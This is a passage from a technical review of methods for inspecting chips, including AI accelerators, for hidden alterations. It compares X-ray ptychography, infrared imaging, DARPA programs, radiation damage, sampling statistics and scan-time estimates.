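Newer methods take both approaches. *Learning neural representations for X-ray ptychography reconstruction with unknown probes* (2025) presents a network that, like the self-supervised one, is trained from scratch on each dataset, and reports better images than existing methods when data are sparse or noisy. *LamiGauss* (Chen, Biguri and colleagues, 2025) represents the volume as soft-edged blobs, as *BeST* does, and fits them directly to a few laminography images. *Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging with Data-Consistent Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging* (2026) combines a trained diffusion model with measurements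 from the Swiss instrument, but the samples were mouse brain.

### Networks that work on new samples

A network trained on one chip is of limited use if every new chip needs a full conventional scan for training. Kang and colleagues expected attentional ptycho-tomography to need retraining for chips with very different structures, such as wires at 45 degrees.

*Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks* (Vong, Henke et al., 2025) reports that the X-ray beam matters as much as the sample. The team simulated diffraction patterns by combining artificial objects, such as overlapping random shapes, with beams measured in real experiments. A network trained on these patterns worked on real samples that were not in its training data, including an integrated circuit. For the circuit, it scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement at different levels of detail, compared with 0.51 for a network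 trained on real measurements of a test pattern. The network trained on simulated patterns failed on data from another instrument with a very different beam, but a single network could learn four dissimilar beams.

On one large dataset, the method was about 555 times faster than conventional software. Its images were less detailed and less accurate, so Vong and colleagues recommend it for steering an experiment, for example to find the right region before a careful scan. It speeds up only the computing and does not reduce the number of measurements.

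Vong, Henke and colleagues (2026) added a correction that fits the output to the measured diffraction patterns in a follow-up paper, *Contrast-invariant deep ptychography neural networks*. Together with other changes, this reduced the disagreement with the data by up to a factor of five across five datasets. The correction usually adjusts only two numbers for a whole dataset, so it can fix the contrast but can't restore a wire that the network left out.

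Zheng, Kamdin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Augmented Acceleration of Iterative Ptychographic Reconstruction*, take a more cautious approach. Their software runs a few conventional rounds, uses a network once to jump ahead, and then returns to conventional rounds. The jump briefly worsens the fit to the data, and the later rounds improve it again. A mistake by the network is less dangerous with this method because the software keeps correcting the image against all the measurements. In tests on 100 samples from different years than the training data, the method reached similar or better quality in about half the time. A synchrotron in Berkeley already uses it routinely.

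### What a learned prior can hide

A network that has learned where vias normally sit may draw one where someone has left it out. The published tests don't show how often this would happen. Kang and colleagues trained and tested the ptycho-tomography network on the same chip, and the self-supervised method also used only one chip. Neither study included a planted alteration. Vong and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues tested on samples the networks had not been trained on, but they scored general image quality, which a small alteration barely affects. For instance, the ptycho-tomography test region contains about 600 million voxels. A via 56 nm on each side would fill 64 of them, so missing it would raise the bit-error rate by about one in ten million.

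It seems natural to require that the reconstruction agree with the measurements. This does rule out many mistakes, but not all. Suppose an X-ray passes through two layers and only one of them contains a wire. With 1 for metal and 0 for insulation, the measurement is the sum of the two:

`1 + 0 = 0 + 1`

If the wire is in the upper layer of almost every chip used for training, the network will put it there. If someone has moved it to the lower layer, the reconstruction will be wrong but still fit the measurement perfectly. X-rays at other angles can distinguish the two cases, but a sparse scan may not include the angles needed. A second wire would be easier to detect because it would raise the measured sum to 2.

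Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) describe this in general terms in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*. They divide any object into a part that the measurements determine reliably and a "null" part that leaves little or no trace in them. Only the prior can supply the null part, so enforcing agreement with the data can correct errors in the measured part but does not detect those in the null part.

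In laminography, the missing cone belongs to the null part and mainly affects the vertical direction. A thin gap between a via and the wire above it would disconnect the two but could change the measurements very little. The self-supervised method never learns what a normal chip looks like, so it can't fill in a missing via based on other chips. But its total-variation term favours fewer boundaries, so it could close such a gap or erase a small isolated piece of metal.

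*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a partial guarantee. It proves that if a program correctly reconstructs an object with a certain detail, it can wrongly add the same detail to an object without it only when the detail is almost invisible in the measurements. The paper also provides a way to test for such errors without knowing the true object, but shows that some small ones are unavoidable. An inspector therefore needs to know whether the smallest change that matters electrically would stand out from the noise. Fewer photons and fewer angles both make that less likely.

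This problem already occurs in medical imaging. *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (2026) cites studies in which reconstructions of MRI scans scored well but missed rare abnormalities. It also describes methods that use the prior to find anomalies, by looking for places where the measurements shift the image away from the network's prior. A chip inspector could do something similar, and could also leave a few angles out of the reconstruction and check whether the finished volume predicts the measurements at those angles. Both checks work only if the alteration leaves a visible trace in the measurements.

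To find out how well these methods work, researchers would need to test the networks on altered chips, for example with a wire cut by a focused ion beam, or at least on X-ray measurements simulated from an altered layout. Changing the design file instead, as Puschner and colleagues did, would not be enough. The chip would still be normal, so a network that always fills in normal structure would reconstruct it correctly and seem to pass the test.

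## Inspecting a chip that must keep working

Cutting a pillar out of a chip permanently stops it working, and thinning the whole die to 20 micrometres may do the same. Infrared imaging requires much less preparation. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transmits light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nm or more, so a camera can record the transistors while the chip runs. The camera must be behind the die because metal layers cover the front. The method's weakness is its low resolution.

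### What infrared light can resolve

The finest pattern that a lens can resolve has a pitch of

`pitch = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)`

The numerical aperture is *n* · sin θ, where *n* is the refractive index of the material in front of the lens and θ is half the angle of the widest cone of light the lens accepts. In air *n* is 1, so the aperture can't exceed 1. To get past this limit, analysts place a small dome of silicon or gallium arsenide, called a solid immersion lens, directly against the back of the chip. Light then passes from the die into the dome without crossing any air. *Integrated Circuit Super-Resolution Failure Analysis with Solid Immersion Lenses* (Vigil, Lu and colleagues, 2014) compares two designs and gives a theoretical limit of 3.5 for the aperture. The table applies the formula to two infrared wavelengths.

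| Lens | Numerical aperture | Finest pitch at 1,050 nm | Finest pitch at 1,310 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lens in air | 0.5 | 1,050 nm | 1,310 nm |
| Best possible lens in air | 1.0 | 525 nm | 655 nm |
| Immersion lens, simpler design | 2.6 | 202 nm | 252 nm |
| Immersion lens, stronger design | 3.4 | 154 nm | 193 nm |
| Theoretical limit | 3.5 | 150 nm | 187 nm |

Even the theoretical limit of 150 nm is more than four times the finest metal pitch in Intel's 10 nm process, which is 36 nm. Only the topmost metal layers of that process have a pitch above 150 nm, and all the finer layers block the view of them from the back. Vigil and colleagues wrote in 2014 that commercial imaging from the back already could not resolve the smallest transistor spacing then in production, at the 22 nm node. On a modern chip, infrared light can show large blocks such as memories, but not the wires between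 neighbouring gates.

They also report making the laser's focus about 20 percent smaller by shaping the beam, and improving the resolution by 30 percent by reconstructing the image with a dictionary of known circuit shapes. If both gains applied in full to the 150 nm limit, the resolution would be about 84 nm, still more than twice the finest pitch. The dictionary also biases the image towards shapes that chips normally contain, so it could hide an alteration, as a learned prior can in X-ray imaging.

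The stronger design of immersion lens works well only if the thickness of the silicon is right to within micrometres, but ordinary polishing is accurate to only about 5 micrometres. Vigil and colleagues corrected the resulting blur with a mirror that changes shape, and obtained a sharp image of a sample that was 11 micrometres too thin.

Laser voltage imaging shows which transistors are switching, which a picture of the chip's shapes cannot. A laser scans the transistors from the back while the chip runs. The charge moving in a transistor changes the reflected light by a few parts per million, and a filter tuned to one frequency picks out the transistors that switch at that rate. An inspector could use this to look for activity in places that should be idle, but a Trojan that has not been triggered may show none. Operators must also limit the laser's power, because too much alters the transistors.

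### TRUST and IRIS

DARPA has funded two programs that tried to check chips at least partly without destroying them. One, TRUST in Integrated Circuits, began in 2007. *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) lists three tasks: checking a chip's design, checking a chip made in an untrusted factory, and checking the configuration of an FPGA. Raytheon worked on all three, with partners that included BAE Systems and the design-software company Cadence, while Luna worked only on FPGAs. The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California (USC) investigated X-ray imaging with Stanford, Argonne and the microscope maker Xradia.

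Three further teams designed the tests and assessed the results. ISI also made the test chips, MIT Lincoln Laboratory led a red team, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory defined the measures of success. According to Defense Industry Daily, USC's contract for test chips was worth $13 million, slightly more than Raytheon's first contract of $11.9 million.

According to DARPA's *TRUST*, any change to a chip counted as a detection target, malicious or not. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the goals for the first of three one-year phases. For a chip from an untrusted factory, a team had 480 hours of human and machine time to examine 100,000 transistors. It had to find 90 percent of the altered ones and wrongly flag no more than one in a thousand. That rate allows 100 false alarms on such a chip and a million on a chip with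 a billion transistors. In the later phases, teams had to examine larger chips in less time and make fewer mistakes.

Collins describes TRUST's factory task as a combination of destructive and non-destructive methods, in which the teams could delayer only one device. The X-ray team's method was meant to leave the chip intact. Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource's *X-ray Nanotomography Imaging for Circuit Integrity* (2011) reports a resolution of 30 nm in a field 30 micrometres wide, with the layers clearly separated.

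*X-ray Nanoscope for Electronics Assurance* (Martz, Kallman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the team took that chip out of its carrier and thinned it from the back to shorten the scan. Even so, scanning a whole chip would have taken an estimated 1,000 days. When the funding ended, DARPA sent the program's X-ray microscope to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which still needed a synchrotron beam to run it. DARPA's program manager wrote in April 2013 that the microscope was "not yet a turn-key RE [reverse engineering] solution".

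The successor program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), began in 2010. DARPA's *IRIS* describes its aim as deriving the function of digital, analogue and mixed chips non-destructively, given only limited specifications. This was more ambitious than TRUST, which had assumed that a trusted version of the design existed at some stage for inspectors to compare with the chip. IRIS teams would have to work out an unfamiliar circuit from images that could not resolve its smallest parts. The program also sought ways to predict a chip's lifetime from a few samples.

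Raytheon received $10 million in July 2011, according to DARPA's *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated CircuitS (IRIS)* (2011). USC again made the test chips, under contracts of $6.6 million in 2011 and $8.4 million in 2012. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reports that Draper and French, who led the work at ISI, planned about ten designs over three years. These chips are useful for testing because their makers know exactly what they contain and so can score every answer.

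SRI International, another participant, built a microscope that scans a chip with a narrow infrared laser beam. DARPA (2014) announced in September of that year that SRI had provided this technology to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana, where engineers would use it to examine suspect and counterfeit chips. DARPA described the laser as probing circuits "at nanometer levels". Infrared light cannot produce images that fine, according to the resolution formula, but a laser can measure how a circuit responds without resolving its parts.

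In *Non-Invasive Recognition of Poorly Resolved Integrated Circuit Elements*, Matlin, Agrawal and Stoker (2014) of SRI used such responses, combining several images of the same area taken from the back of a chip. Some images recorded reflected light, and others recorded how the voltage changed as the laser hit each point. A machine-learning program then recognised components ranging from transistors to whole logic cells, including some whose distinguishing features were too small to resolve. Its accuracy rose as the team added more kinds of image. Matlin and colleagues call this a significant step towards non-invasive reverse engineering, although a netlist also requires the wires between the cells.

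Public accounts of IRIS from 2014 onwards mostly concern counterfeits and reliability. In December of that year, DARPA (2014) described a "virtual lab" in which researchers stress chips under realistic loads, and mentioned a non-destructive technique that it called proprietary. ISI's listed work on the program includes methods for detecting counterfeit FPGAs and for discovering the function of hidden circuit blocks. DARPA says on its page that IRIS is complete but gives no results there. None of these accounts describes a team deriving the function of a whole chip without damaging it. Because some of the work was proprietary, this omission is weak evidence that the program failed, but the accounts give an inspector no demonstrated method to use.

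IARPA's later program, RAVEN, also began with an X-ray team. USC Viterbi's *In the News* (2017) reports that ISI, one of four research groups, aimed to image a square centimetre within 25 days using ptychographic X-ray tomography. Varioscale, another of the groups, delayered the 10 nm chips that DiBattista and colleagues later described.

### Counting gates on a chip in use

Andrew Huang, who publishes as bunnie, developed a method called Infra-Red, In-Situ inspection, which is unrelated to the DARPA program with the same initials. Huang (2023) shines infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nm through the back of a chip and photographs it with a slightly modified ordinary digital camera. The chip can stay on its circuit board if its package leaves the back of the die exposed.

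At first Huang had to focus each picture by hand and select the few sharp ones. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, from bunniestudios, describes an automated machine that images whole chips in minutes at a resolution of about a micrometre. Huang expects most users to have a cheaper set-up and compare their pictures with reference images from the few people who own the machine.

The images show how many processor cores a chip has, how much memory, and which other large blocks. On a 130 nm chip, each cell appears as a mottled dot, and Huang thinks there is a reasonable chance of counting all the gates. On a 22 nm chip, a gate may be only a few pixels wide, and the count could be off by up to a couple of dozen extra flip-flops. The back of that chip was ground but not polished, and a smoother surface should give a sharper picture. Software to count the gates automatically was still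 unfinished.

The images reveal little about the upper wiring, so Huang pairs them with an electrical test. Most chips contain a scan chain, an extra path that links their registers so that the factory can load test patterns and read out the results. A Trojan can defeat this test if it is used without the images, by detecting the test and producing correct outputs while it runs. This requires extra gates to detect the test and compute both the correct and the malicious outputs, and the infrared image limits how many extra gates there can be.

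The electrical test must therefore be difficult enough that cheating would take more gates than the image could miss. That means dozens of gates at 22 nm and hundreds at the most advanced nodes. For comparison, one of the controllers that Efe and colleagues used to test language models has only 111 gates. Huang proposes the method mainly for small security chips at nodes such as 22 or 28 nm. Their makers would have to expose and polish the back of the die and share the test patterns, which they normally keep secret. Many makers also permanently disable the scan chain after the factory test.

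### What each method does to the chip

The table covers the preparation that each method requires as well as the measurement.

| Method | Package | Silicon under the circuit | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayering | Removed | Ground or etched away when working from the back | Destroyed |
| X-ray tomography of a pillar | Removed | Cut with the pillar | Severed from its surroundings |
| X-ray laminography of the 16 nm chip | Removed | Polished to 20 micrometres | Layers intact, exposed to X-rays |
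| NIST laboratory instrument | Removed | Thinned to 8.5 micrometres and coated with platinum | Some wiring removed, exposed to X-rays and stray electrons |
| X-ray tomography at micrometre resolution | Stays on | Untouched | Exposed to X-rays |
| Infrared with an immersion lens | Open at the back | Polished to a set thickness | Untouched |
| Huang's infrared inspection | Open at the back | Polished for the best images | Untouched |

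A chip can still work after its back is opened and polished, as it must for laser voltage imaging. Preparing a chip for laminography is much more invasive. Removing the die from its package cuts its connections to power and data, so inspectors would have to repackage it before returning it. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* reports that scanning a complete off-the-shelf chip this way would require a more powerful X-ray source than the Swiss team had for its 2017 experiment.

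### X-ray dose and survival

X-rays can damage even an uncut chip. They free electrons in the thin insulating films of the transistors. The electrons escape quickly, but some of the positive charges they leave behind get trapped and shift the voltage at which the transistor switches. An n-type transistor then turns on too easily and may leak current when it should be off, while a p-type transistor becomes harder to turn on. Thinner films trap less charge, so the effect should be smaller in newer chips.

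The best test of whether chips survive scanning used ordinary X-ray tomography, which shows the package, the die and the wires that connect them, but not the circuit. Dogan, Alam and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing the Impact of X-ray Tomography on the Reliability of Integrated Circuits*, repeatedly scanned twelve flash memories and four FPGAs with the power off, and tested them after each scan. A scan good enough to identify a counterfeit takes about two hours at the highest voltage they used.

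Chips made with older processes fared worse. In flash memories from a 400 nm process, erasing took longer and longer, and most of these chips eventually failed. At the highest voltage, the first chip failed after a total of 3 hours and 45 minutes of exposure. Flash memories from a 150 nm process hardly changed in 7 hours and 45 minutes. The 90 and 45 nm FPGAs also kept working, with only small changes in speed. No memory lost any stored bits. Dogan and colleagues caution that the chips' remaining lifetimes still need investigation.

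Resolving the wiring requires a far higher dose. The unit of dose is the gray, one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram. Published tests of detector chips indicate what some circuits can take:

- *Radiation Effects on Scientific CMOS Detectors for X-ray Astronomy* describes three image sensors that had some degraded pixels but no structural damage after 1,050 gray.
- *X-ray analog pixel array detector for single synchrotron bunch time-resolved imaging* reports that the half of a chip modified to resist radiation still worked at 600,000 gray, with more leakage.
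- *Medipix3 proton and carbon ion measurements across full energy ranges* cites a detector chip that still worked after 4.6 million gray.

These figures are the doses given in the tests, not the doses at which the chips failed. The dose in *Medipix3 proton and carbon ion measurements across full energy ranges* (2021) is nearly eight times that in *X-ray analog pixel array detector for single synchrotron bunch time-resolved imaging* (2010) and more than 4,000 times that in *Radiation Effects on Scientific CMOS Detectors for X-ray Astronomy* (2024). Detectors are also not typical chips, because they have to withstand radiation in normal use.

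A fine ptychographic scan can deliver a much higher dose. *X-ray nanotomography reveals formation of single diamonds by block copolymer self-assembly* (2023) estimates a dose of 10 billion gray for a scan at the Swiss Light Source, on the same beamline where Kang and colleagues scanned their 16 nm chip. That is about 2,000 times the highest dose in the detector tests. The comparison is only rough, because the sample contained no circuit and the dose for a chip would depend on its materials and the resolution.

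Under the fourth-power law, reducing the dose 2,000-fold to close this gap would make the smallest visible detail nearly seven times larger. If the Swiss laminography close-up delivered a similar dose, the same reduction would worsen its resolution from 18.9 to about 130 nm, or a pitch of 260 nm. An infrared immersion lens can resolve finer detail than that, but it can't record the wiring in three dimensions. Using fewer angles also reduces the dose, about sixteenfold with the self-supervised method of Kang and colleagues, but it makes the reconstruction depend more on its prior.

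Some radiation effects are reversible. MINATEC's *Secure circuits inspected down to the transistor* (2017) reports that researchers in Grenoble used a finely focused synchrotron beam to hold a single transistor permanently on or off. An hour at 150 °C restored it. This suggests that heating might repair a scanned chip, but the experiment targeted individual transistors, and heating can't undo physical damage. Levi and Aeppli mention that too much exposure can deform a chip, and propose using software to correct for this in the images.

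So far, the evidence that chips survive scanning comes from scans at micrometre resolution. Levi and Aeppli write that their method maps a processor's wiring without destroying it, but they describe no electrical test of a chip after a scan. The accounts of the Stanford scans for TRUST don't describe one either. A convincing demonstration would involve testing a working chip, scanning it finely enough to resolve its lower wiring, testing it again and then running it long enough to reveal early failures.

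### Stacked dies and wiring on the back

Some packages contain several stacked dies. Infrared light passes through the silicon of the nearest die but not its metal layers, so the dies beyond it stay hidden.

X-rays pass through metal, but a stack of dies may be too thick for them. The slanting beam of the Swiss laminography instrument would travel about 825 micrometres through a stack of eight dies, each 50 micrometres thick. At 6,000 electronvolts, the silicon alone would let through only about one photon in a trillion. Higher-energy X-rays go deeper but record fine detail less well. Thinning helps only with the outermost die, and separating the stack would break the connections between the dies.

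Some chips, such as those made with Intel's 18A process, have power wires on the back. Infrared light could reach the standard cells only through any gaps between these wires, so it would show only part of the circuit. Thinning such a chip from the back for an X-ray scan would cut into the power wires. An unthinned chip might still be scanned from a suitable angle, but the coarse power wires would absorb some of the X-rays and overlap with the fine wiring in every image.

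### How many chips to destroy

When a fraction *f* of a large stock is altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one altered chip is

`1 − (1 − f)ⁿ`

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips contains no altered ones is (0.99)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, this must be no more than 0.05. Since ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, inspectors need 299 samples. When the altered fraction *f* is small, they need roughly 3/*f* samples.

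The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the stock. The next table gives the exact results, rounded, for a stock of 100,000 chips.

| Altered chips | Chance of picking one by destroying 1,000 | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 100 | 63% | 2,950 |
| 10 | 10% | 25,900 |
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |

Sampling works best when a factory alters the masks, the patterns it uses to make every chip of a design, because all the chips then contain the change and one sample is enough.

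These figures also assume that inspectors recognise an altered chip whenever they take one apart. If they recognise only half of the altered chips, *f* in the formula must be halved, and they need 598 samples instead of 299.

The same arithmetic determines how much testing an inspection method needs. Wilt and colleagues calculate that a team must examine 2,302 unaltered transistors without a false alarm to show, with 90 percent confidence, that the method's false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand. Puschner and colleagues found all 30 planted changes on their three older chips, but this shows with 95 percent confidence only that their method finds at least about 90 percent of such changes.

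Infrared inspection could help inspectors choose which chips to destroy. They could photograph every chip, compare the pictures, and destroy the few chips that look different, along with a random selection. At five minutes per chip, ten machines running continuously would photograph 100,000 chips in about five weeks. The comparison would expose an added block even if only one chip had it. A chip with a few altered gates or a rerouted wire would look the same as the others, so inspectors would find it only if it were in the random selection.

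### Proposals to inspect AI chips

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements also rely on sampling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors examine the chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips follow them. This is a sensible check on a factory's output, because a change to the masks would appear in every sample. Sampling is much less likely to catch changes to individual chips. With ten samples, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of picking an altered chip only if at least 26 percent of the stock is altered.

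Even checking the factory's work requires matching a scanned layout to the code that describes the hardware, which Baker and colleagues consider an open problem. The red-team study compared small chips with their final layout files, which is easier.

A clean random sample proves little about the chips in use if the owner knows in advance which chips the inspectors will take, or can replace the others after the inspectors leave. Seals and records of each chip's location could help confirm that a chip has not been swapped, but not that its circuit was sound to begin with.

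## Time and cost for a whole modern chip, and what AI could shorten

Nobody has published a timed scan of a whole modern chip at the resolution its finest wiring requires. All the whole-chip times given here are therefore extrapolated from rates measured on much smaller areas or quoted by microscope makers. Most of them are optimistic, because they assume that the rate stays constant and that moving between areas takes no time.

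### From small samples to a square centimetre

The 2019 laminography close-up took 60 hours for a region 40 micrometres wide, at a resolution of about 19 nm. If the region counts as a square, it covers 1,600 of the 100 million square micrometres in a square centimetre:

`(100,000,000 / 1,600) × 60 hours = 3.75 million hours, or about 430 years`

The region was in fact round, which would raise the estimate to about 545 years.

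The 2024 scan of a 7 nm processor recorded 14,000 resolution elements a second, each a cube 4 nm wide. A slab 5 micrometres deep and one square centimetre in area contains 7.8 × 10¹⁵ of these cubes:

`7.8 × 10¹⁵ / 14,000 per second = 5.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 17,700 years`

This shows how much measuring a chip would need, but nobody could scan a whole chip this way. The sample was a pillar, and an inspector would have to cut a square centimetre of chip into about five million such pillars.

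Other X-ray experiments were faster, mostly at coarser resolution. Kang and colleagues took 12.5 hours to scan a 25 by 93 micrometre piece of a 16 nm chip from every angle. At that rate, a square centimetre would take 61 years, or about 5 years with only the 29 angles their neural network requires. Fonseca and colleagues consider two hours enough for the NIST laboratory instrument to scan about 1,200 cubic micrometres, so a square centimetre 5 micrometres deep would take 95 years. The fastest X-ray scan was at Argonne's upgraded synchrotron, where Nikitin and colleagues covered 20 by 20 micrometres in about a minute. A square centimetre would take 174 days at that rate, but the resolution is too coarse for the lower metal layers.

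Electron microscopes are much faster. Intel's 10 nm process has thirteen metal layers, so imaging each one and the vias beneath it requires 26 mosaics. ZEISS states that its 91-beam microscope takes three hours per layer, so all 26 would take 78 hours. If the lowest ten mosaics need 1 nm pixels, at 37 hours each, the total rises to about 17 days. Delayering takes additional time. The trade journal Electronic Device Failure Analysis estimated in 2019 that five layers would take more than 90 days with a single beam and 10 nm pixels.

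AI accelerators are larger than a square centimetre. Lithography machines expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits a die to about 8.6 square centimetres. Nvidia's H100 is close to that limit at 8.14 square centimetres, and its successor, Blackwell, combines two dies of about that size. The last column of the table is for a single die of 8 square centimetres.

| Rate taken from | Finest detail | 1 cm² | 8 cm² |
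|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography, 2019 | 18.9 nm | 430 years | 3,400 years |
| Tomography of a pillar, 2024 | 4 nm | 17,700 years | 140,000 years |
| Kang and colleagues, all angles | 14 nm voxels | 61 years | 490 years |
| Kang and colleagues, 29 angles | 14 nm voxels | 5 years | 41 years |
| Argonne full-field microscope, 2025 | 50 nm | 174 days | 3.8 years |
| NIST laboratory instrument, 2026 | 77 nm | 95 years | 760 years |
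| 91-beam electron microscope | 3.5 nm pixels | 3 days | 26 days |
| The same, with 1 nm pixels for ten mosaics | 1 nm pixels | 17 days | 139 days |

An accelerator die is also too large for both the Swiss laminography instrument and PtychoProbe, a new instrument at Argonne. The Swiss instrument's stage travels only 12 millimetres in each direction. PtychoProbe can map 10 by 10 millimetres in two dimensions but takes samples only up to 3 millimetres wide for three-dimensional imaging, according to *The PtychoProbe Beamline*.

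### Forecasts of faster X-ray scans

In 2022 Levi and Aeppli expected that improvements over the next few years would make it possible to map entire chips within hours. They based this largely on brighter sources and better X-ray optics, which together should one day raise the flux by a factor of 10,000. If scanning time fell by the same factor, a square centimetre would take about 16 days at the 2019 resolution and 1.8 years at the 2024 resolution. An accelerator die would take four months and 14 years, respectively.

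Levi and Aeppli's forecast of hours fits a small chip. The one they scanned in 2019 measured 2.5 millimetres on each side, and with 10,000 times the flux it would take about 23 hours. They also propose using the extra flux to reach a resolution of 2 nm in less time than 19 nm took in 2019, but flux used for finer resolution can't also be used to shorten the scan. At the speed they propose for 2 nm, a square centimetre would still take centuries.

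Levi was more confident after the 4 nm result. He said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that after a few upgrades, including more flux, there was "no real barrier" to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. A year later, Aidukas and colleagues, including Levi and Aeppli, wrote that high-resolution X-ray imaging lacks the throughput for large-scale inspection of microchips. Both statements can be true if the service examines only selected regions, because Levi was describing what is possible and gave no time per chip.

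### What the upgraded synchrotrons have delivered

Before its upgrade, the Swiss Light Source could use only a few percent of its X-rays for ptychography, because the rest were not coherent. Holler and colleagues expected the upgrade to provide about 40 times as much coherent light, and they expected further changes to the beamline to raise the total gain to as much as 10,000 times. The institute later estimated, in *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach*, a gain of up to 100 times for the beamline that produced the chip images. A 40-fold gain in speed would reduce the estimated time for a square centimetre to 11 years at 19 nm and about 440 years at 4 nm.

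*SLS 2.0 commissioning progress* (Aiba, 2026) reports that the accelerator began commissioning in January 2025 and reached its intended beam current within three months. The chip-imaging beamline is further behind. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes entirely new optics designed for coherent light and a fast shutter to handle the expected X-ray power. But in mid-2026 the Paul Scherrer Institute reported that it had postponed installing the mirrors, and it still listed the coherent flux as "to be determined". The beamline may well achieve the forecast gain, but nobody has measured it there yet.

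Argonne is further along. The upgrade to its Advanced Photon Source received final approval in January 2026, and the facility is fully operational, according to HPCAT's *APS Upgrade Update*. Vogt's *The Upgraded APS* describes the beams as up to 500 times brighter than before.

A brighter beam speeds up a scan only if the detector can keep pace. An earlier Argonne instrument, described in *The Velociprobe*, imaged a chip in two dimensions at 10 nm resolution, covering 90,000 resolution elements a second. At that rate, a single view of a square centimetre would take 129 days, and a three-dimensional scan needs hundreds or thousands of views. The detector was already running at its full continuous rate of 3,000 frames a second, so a brighter beam alone would not have made the scan faster.

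The 2019 close-up needed about 1.4 million diffraction patterns, so a square centimetre would need about 87 billion. A detector that records 3,000 patterns a second would take 11 months to collect them, however bright the beam. Finishing in 16 days would require about 64,000 patterns a second. A wider beam would reduce the number of patterns but require a detector with more pixels. *Time-resolved X-ray Magnetic Circular Dichroism Ptychography at the HERMES beamline* (2026), which concerns magnetic samples and lower-energy X-rays, likewise concludes that brighter sources move the bottleneck to detectors, data acquisition and computing.

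Some of the lost time is mechanical, and better engineering can recover it without AI. In ordinary ptychographic tomography, the stage stops at every scan position for every angle, so 20 positions and 1,000 angles require 20,000 stops. In *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography*, Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues (2026) instead rotate the sample continuously and move it sideways only between rotations, which would leave 20 stops in this example. In practice, the method cut their scanning overhead by a factor of 11. They used a variant of ptychography with a wider beam and tested it mainly on biological samples, so a chip scan at 4 nm may not gain as much.

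### Scanning coarsely and zooming in

Levi and Aeppli call a complete scan at the highest resolution impractical and recommend zooming in on areas of interest. With the improved sources, they expect to survey a square centimetre at 250 nm resolution in under 30 hours. Their 2019 overview took about 30 hours to cover a square 0.3 millimetres wide at 500 nm resolution. At that rate, a square centimetre would take almost four years.

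A resolution of 250 nm corresponds to a pitch of 500 nm, so on Intel's 10 nm process the survey would resolve only the top two of thirteen metal layers. It could reveal an added block or a rerouted power line, but not a changed connection between two gates.

With 10,000 times the flux, each close-up would take about 22 seconds, so a day of close-ups would cover 6 percent of a square centimetre. That is enough to examine a particular circuit, such as the one that stores a chip's keys, but not to search reliably for a change that could be anywhere, because a day of close-ups at random positions would have only a 6 percent chance of including it.

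Another plan, proposed in the 2019 article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, is to use electron microscopy only for the lowest five layers and another method, possibly synchrotron tomography, for the coarser layers above. The article also suggests using compressed sensing, which scans a fraction of the pixels and computes the rest. A demonstration used 20 percent of the pixels in an image of a 14 nm Intel processor. If imaging time also fell fivefold, the 90 days for five layers would drop to about 18. But computing the missing pixels could hide a small alteration, as could the learned priors in X-ray imaging.

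Firms that diagnose faulty chips are moving towards similar combinations. *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026) reports an industry survey in which 72 percent of respondents wanted better non-destructive methods more than better destructive ones. The article predicts that future work will combine non-destructive screening with destructive checks at selected points. This approach suits a chip with a known fault better than one with a hidden Trojan, because the fault's symptoms help show where to look.

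### What the work costs

The synchrotrons are by far the most expensive equipment. Argonne's upgrade cost $815 million and took more than a decade to plan and complete, according to Photonics Online's *Argonne Celebrates Successful Completion Of The Advanced Photon Source Upgrade* (2026). Swisstech's *A glimpse into the invisible* gives a cost of about 129 million Swiss francs for the Swiss upgrade. Many users share these machines. The Paul Scherrer Institute accepts applications from industry and universities, and allocates beam time on the advice of a review committee.

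The scarcity of beam time may therefore matter more than its price. Even at 16 days per square centimetre, a beamline running continuously could scan only 23 square centimetres a year, or about three accelerator dies.

A multi-beam electron microscope costs millions of dollars, but its owner doesn't have to share it. To have a 95 percent chance of finding an alteration present in 1 percent of a large stock of accelerators, inspectors would need to take apart 299 of them. Imaging alone, with 3.5 nm pixels, would take one microscope 21 years, or 21 microscopes one year.

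Commercial prices are hard to compare. ReversePCB's *Professional IC Reverse Engineering & Technical Analysis* quotes 2 to 12 weeks for a full netlist, and $50,000 or more for full circuit extraction at advanced nodes. These are advertised figures, and the vendor doesn't specify how large a circuit they cover. TechInsights' *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering* says even a high-level teardown may take weeks.

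Labour could cost more than the microscope. At SAMSEM's best error rate, a billion metal lines would contain 6.2 million faults. Correcting them at one minute each would take about 103,000 hours and cost roughly $10 million at an assumed $100 an hour.

Computing is cheaper. SAMSEM would need about 4,300 days on one H100 to outline the wires in thirteen metal layers across a square centimetre of chip, imaged with 3.5 nm pixels. A thousand H100s would finish in about four days and cost about $200,000, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each.

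### How much faster analysis would help

If AI speeds up only some of the steps, the others limit the overall gain:

`total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)`

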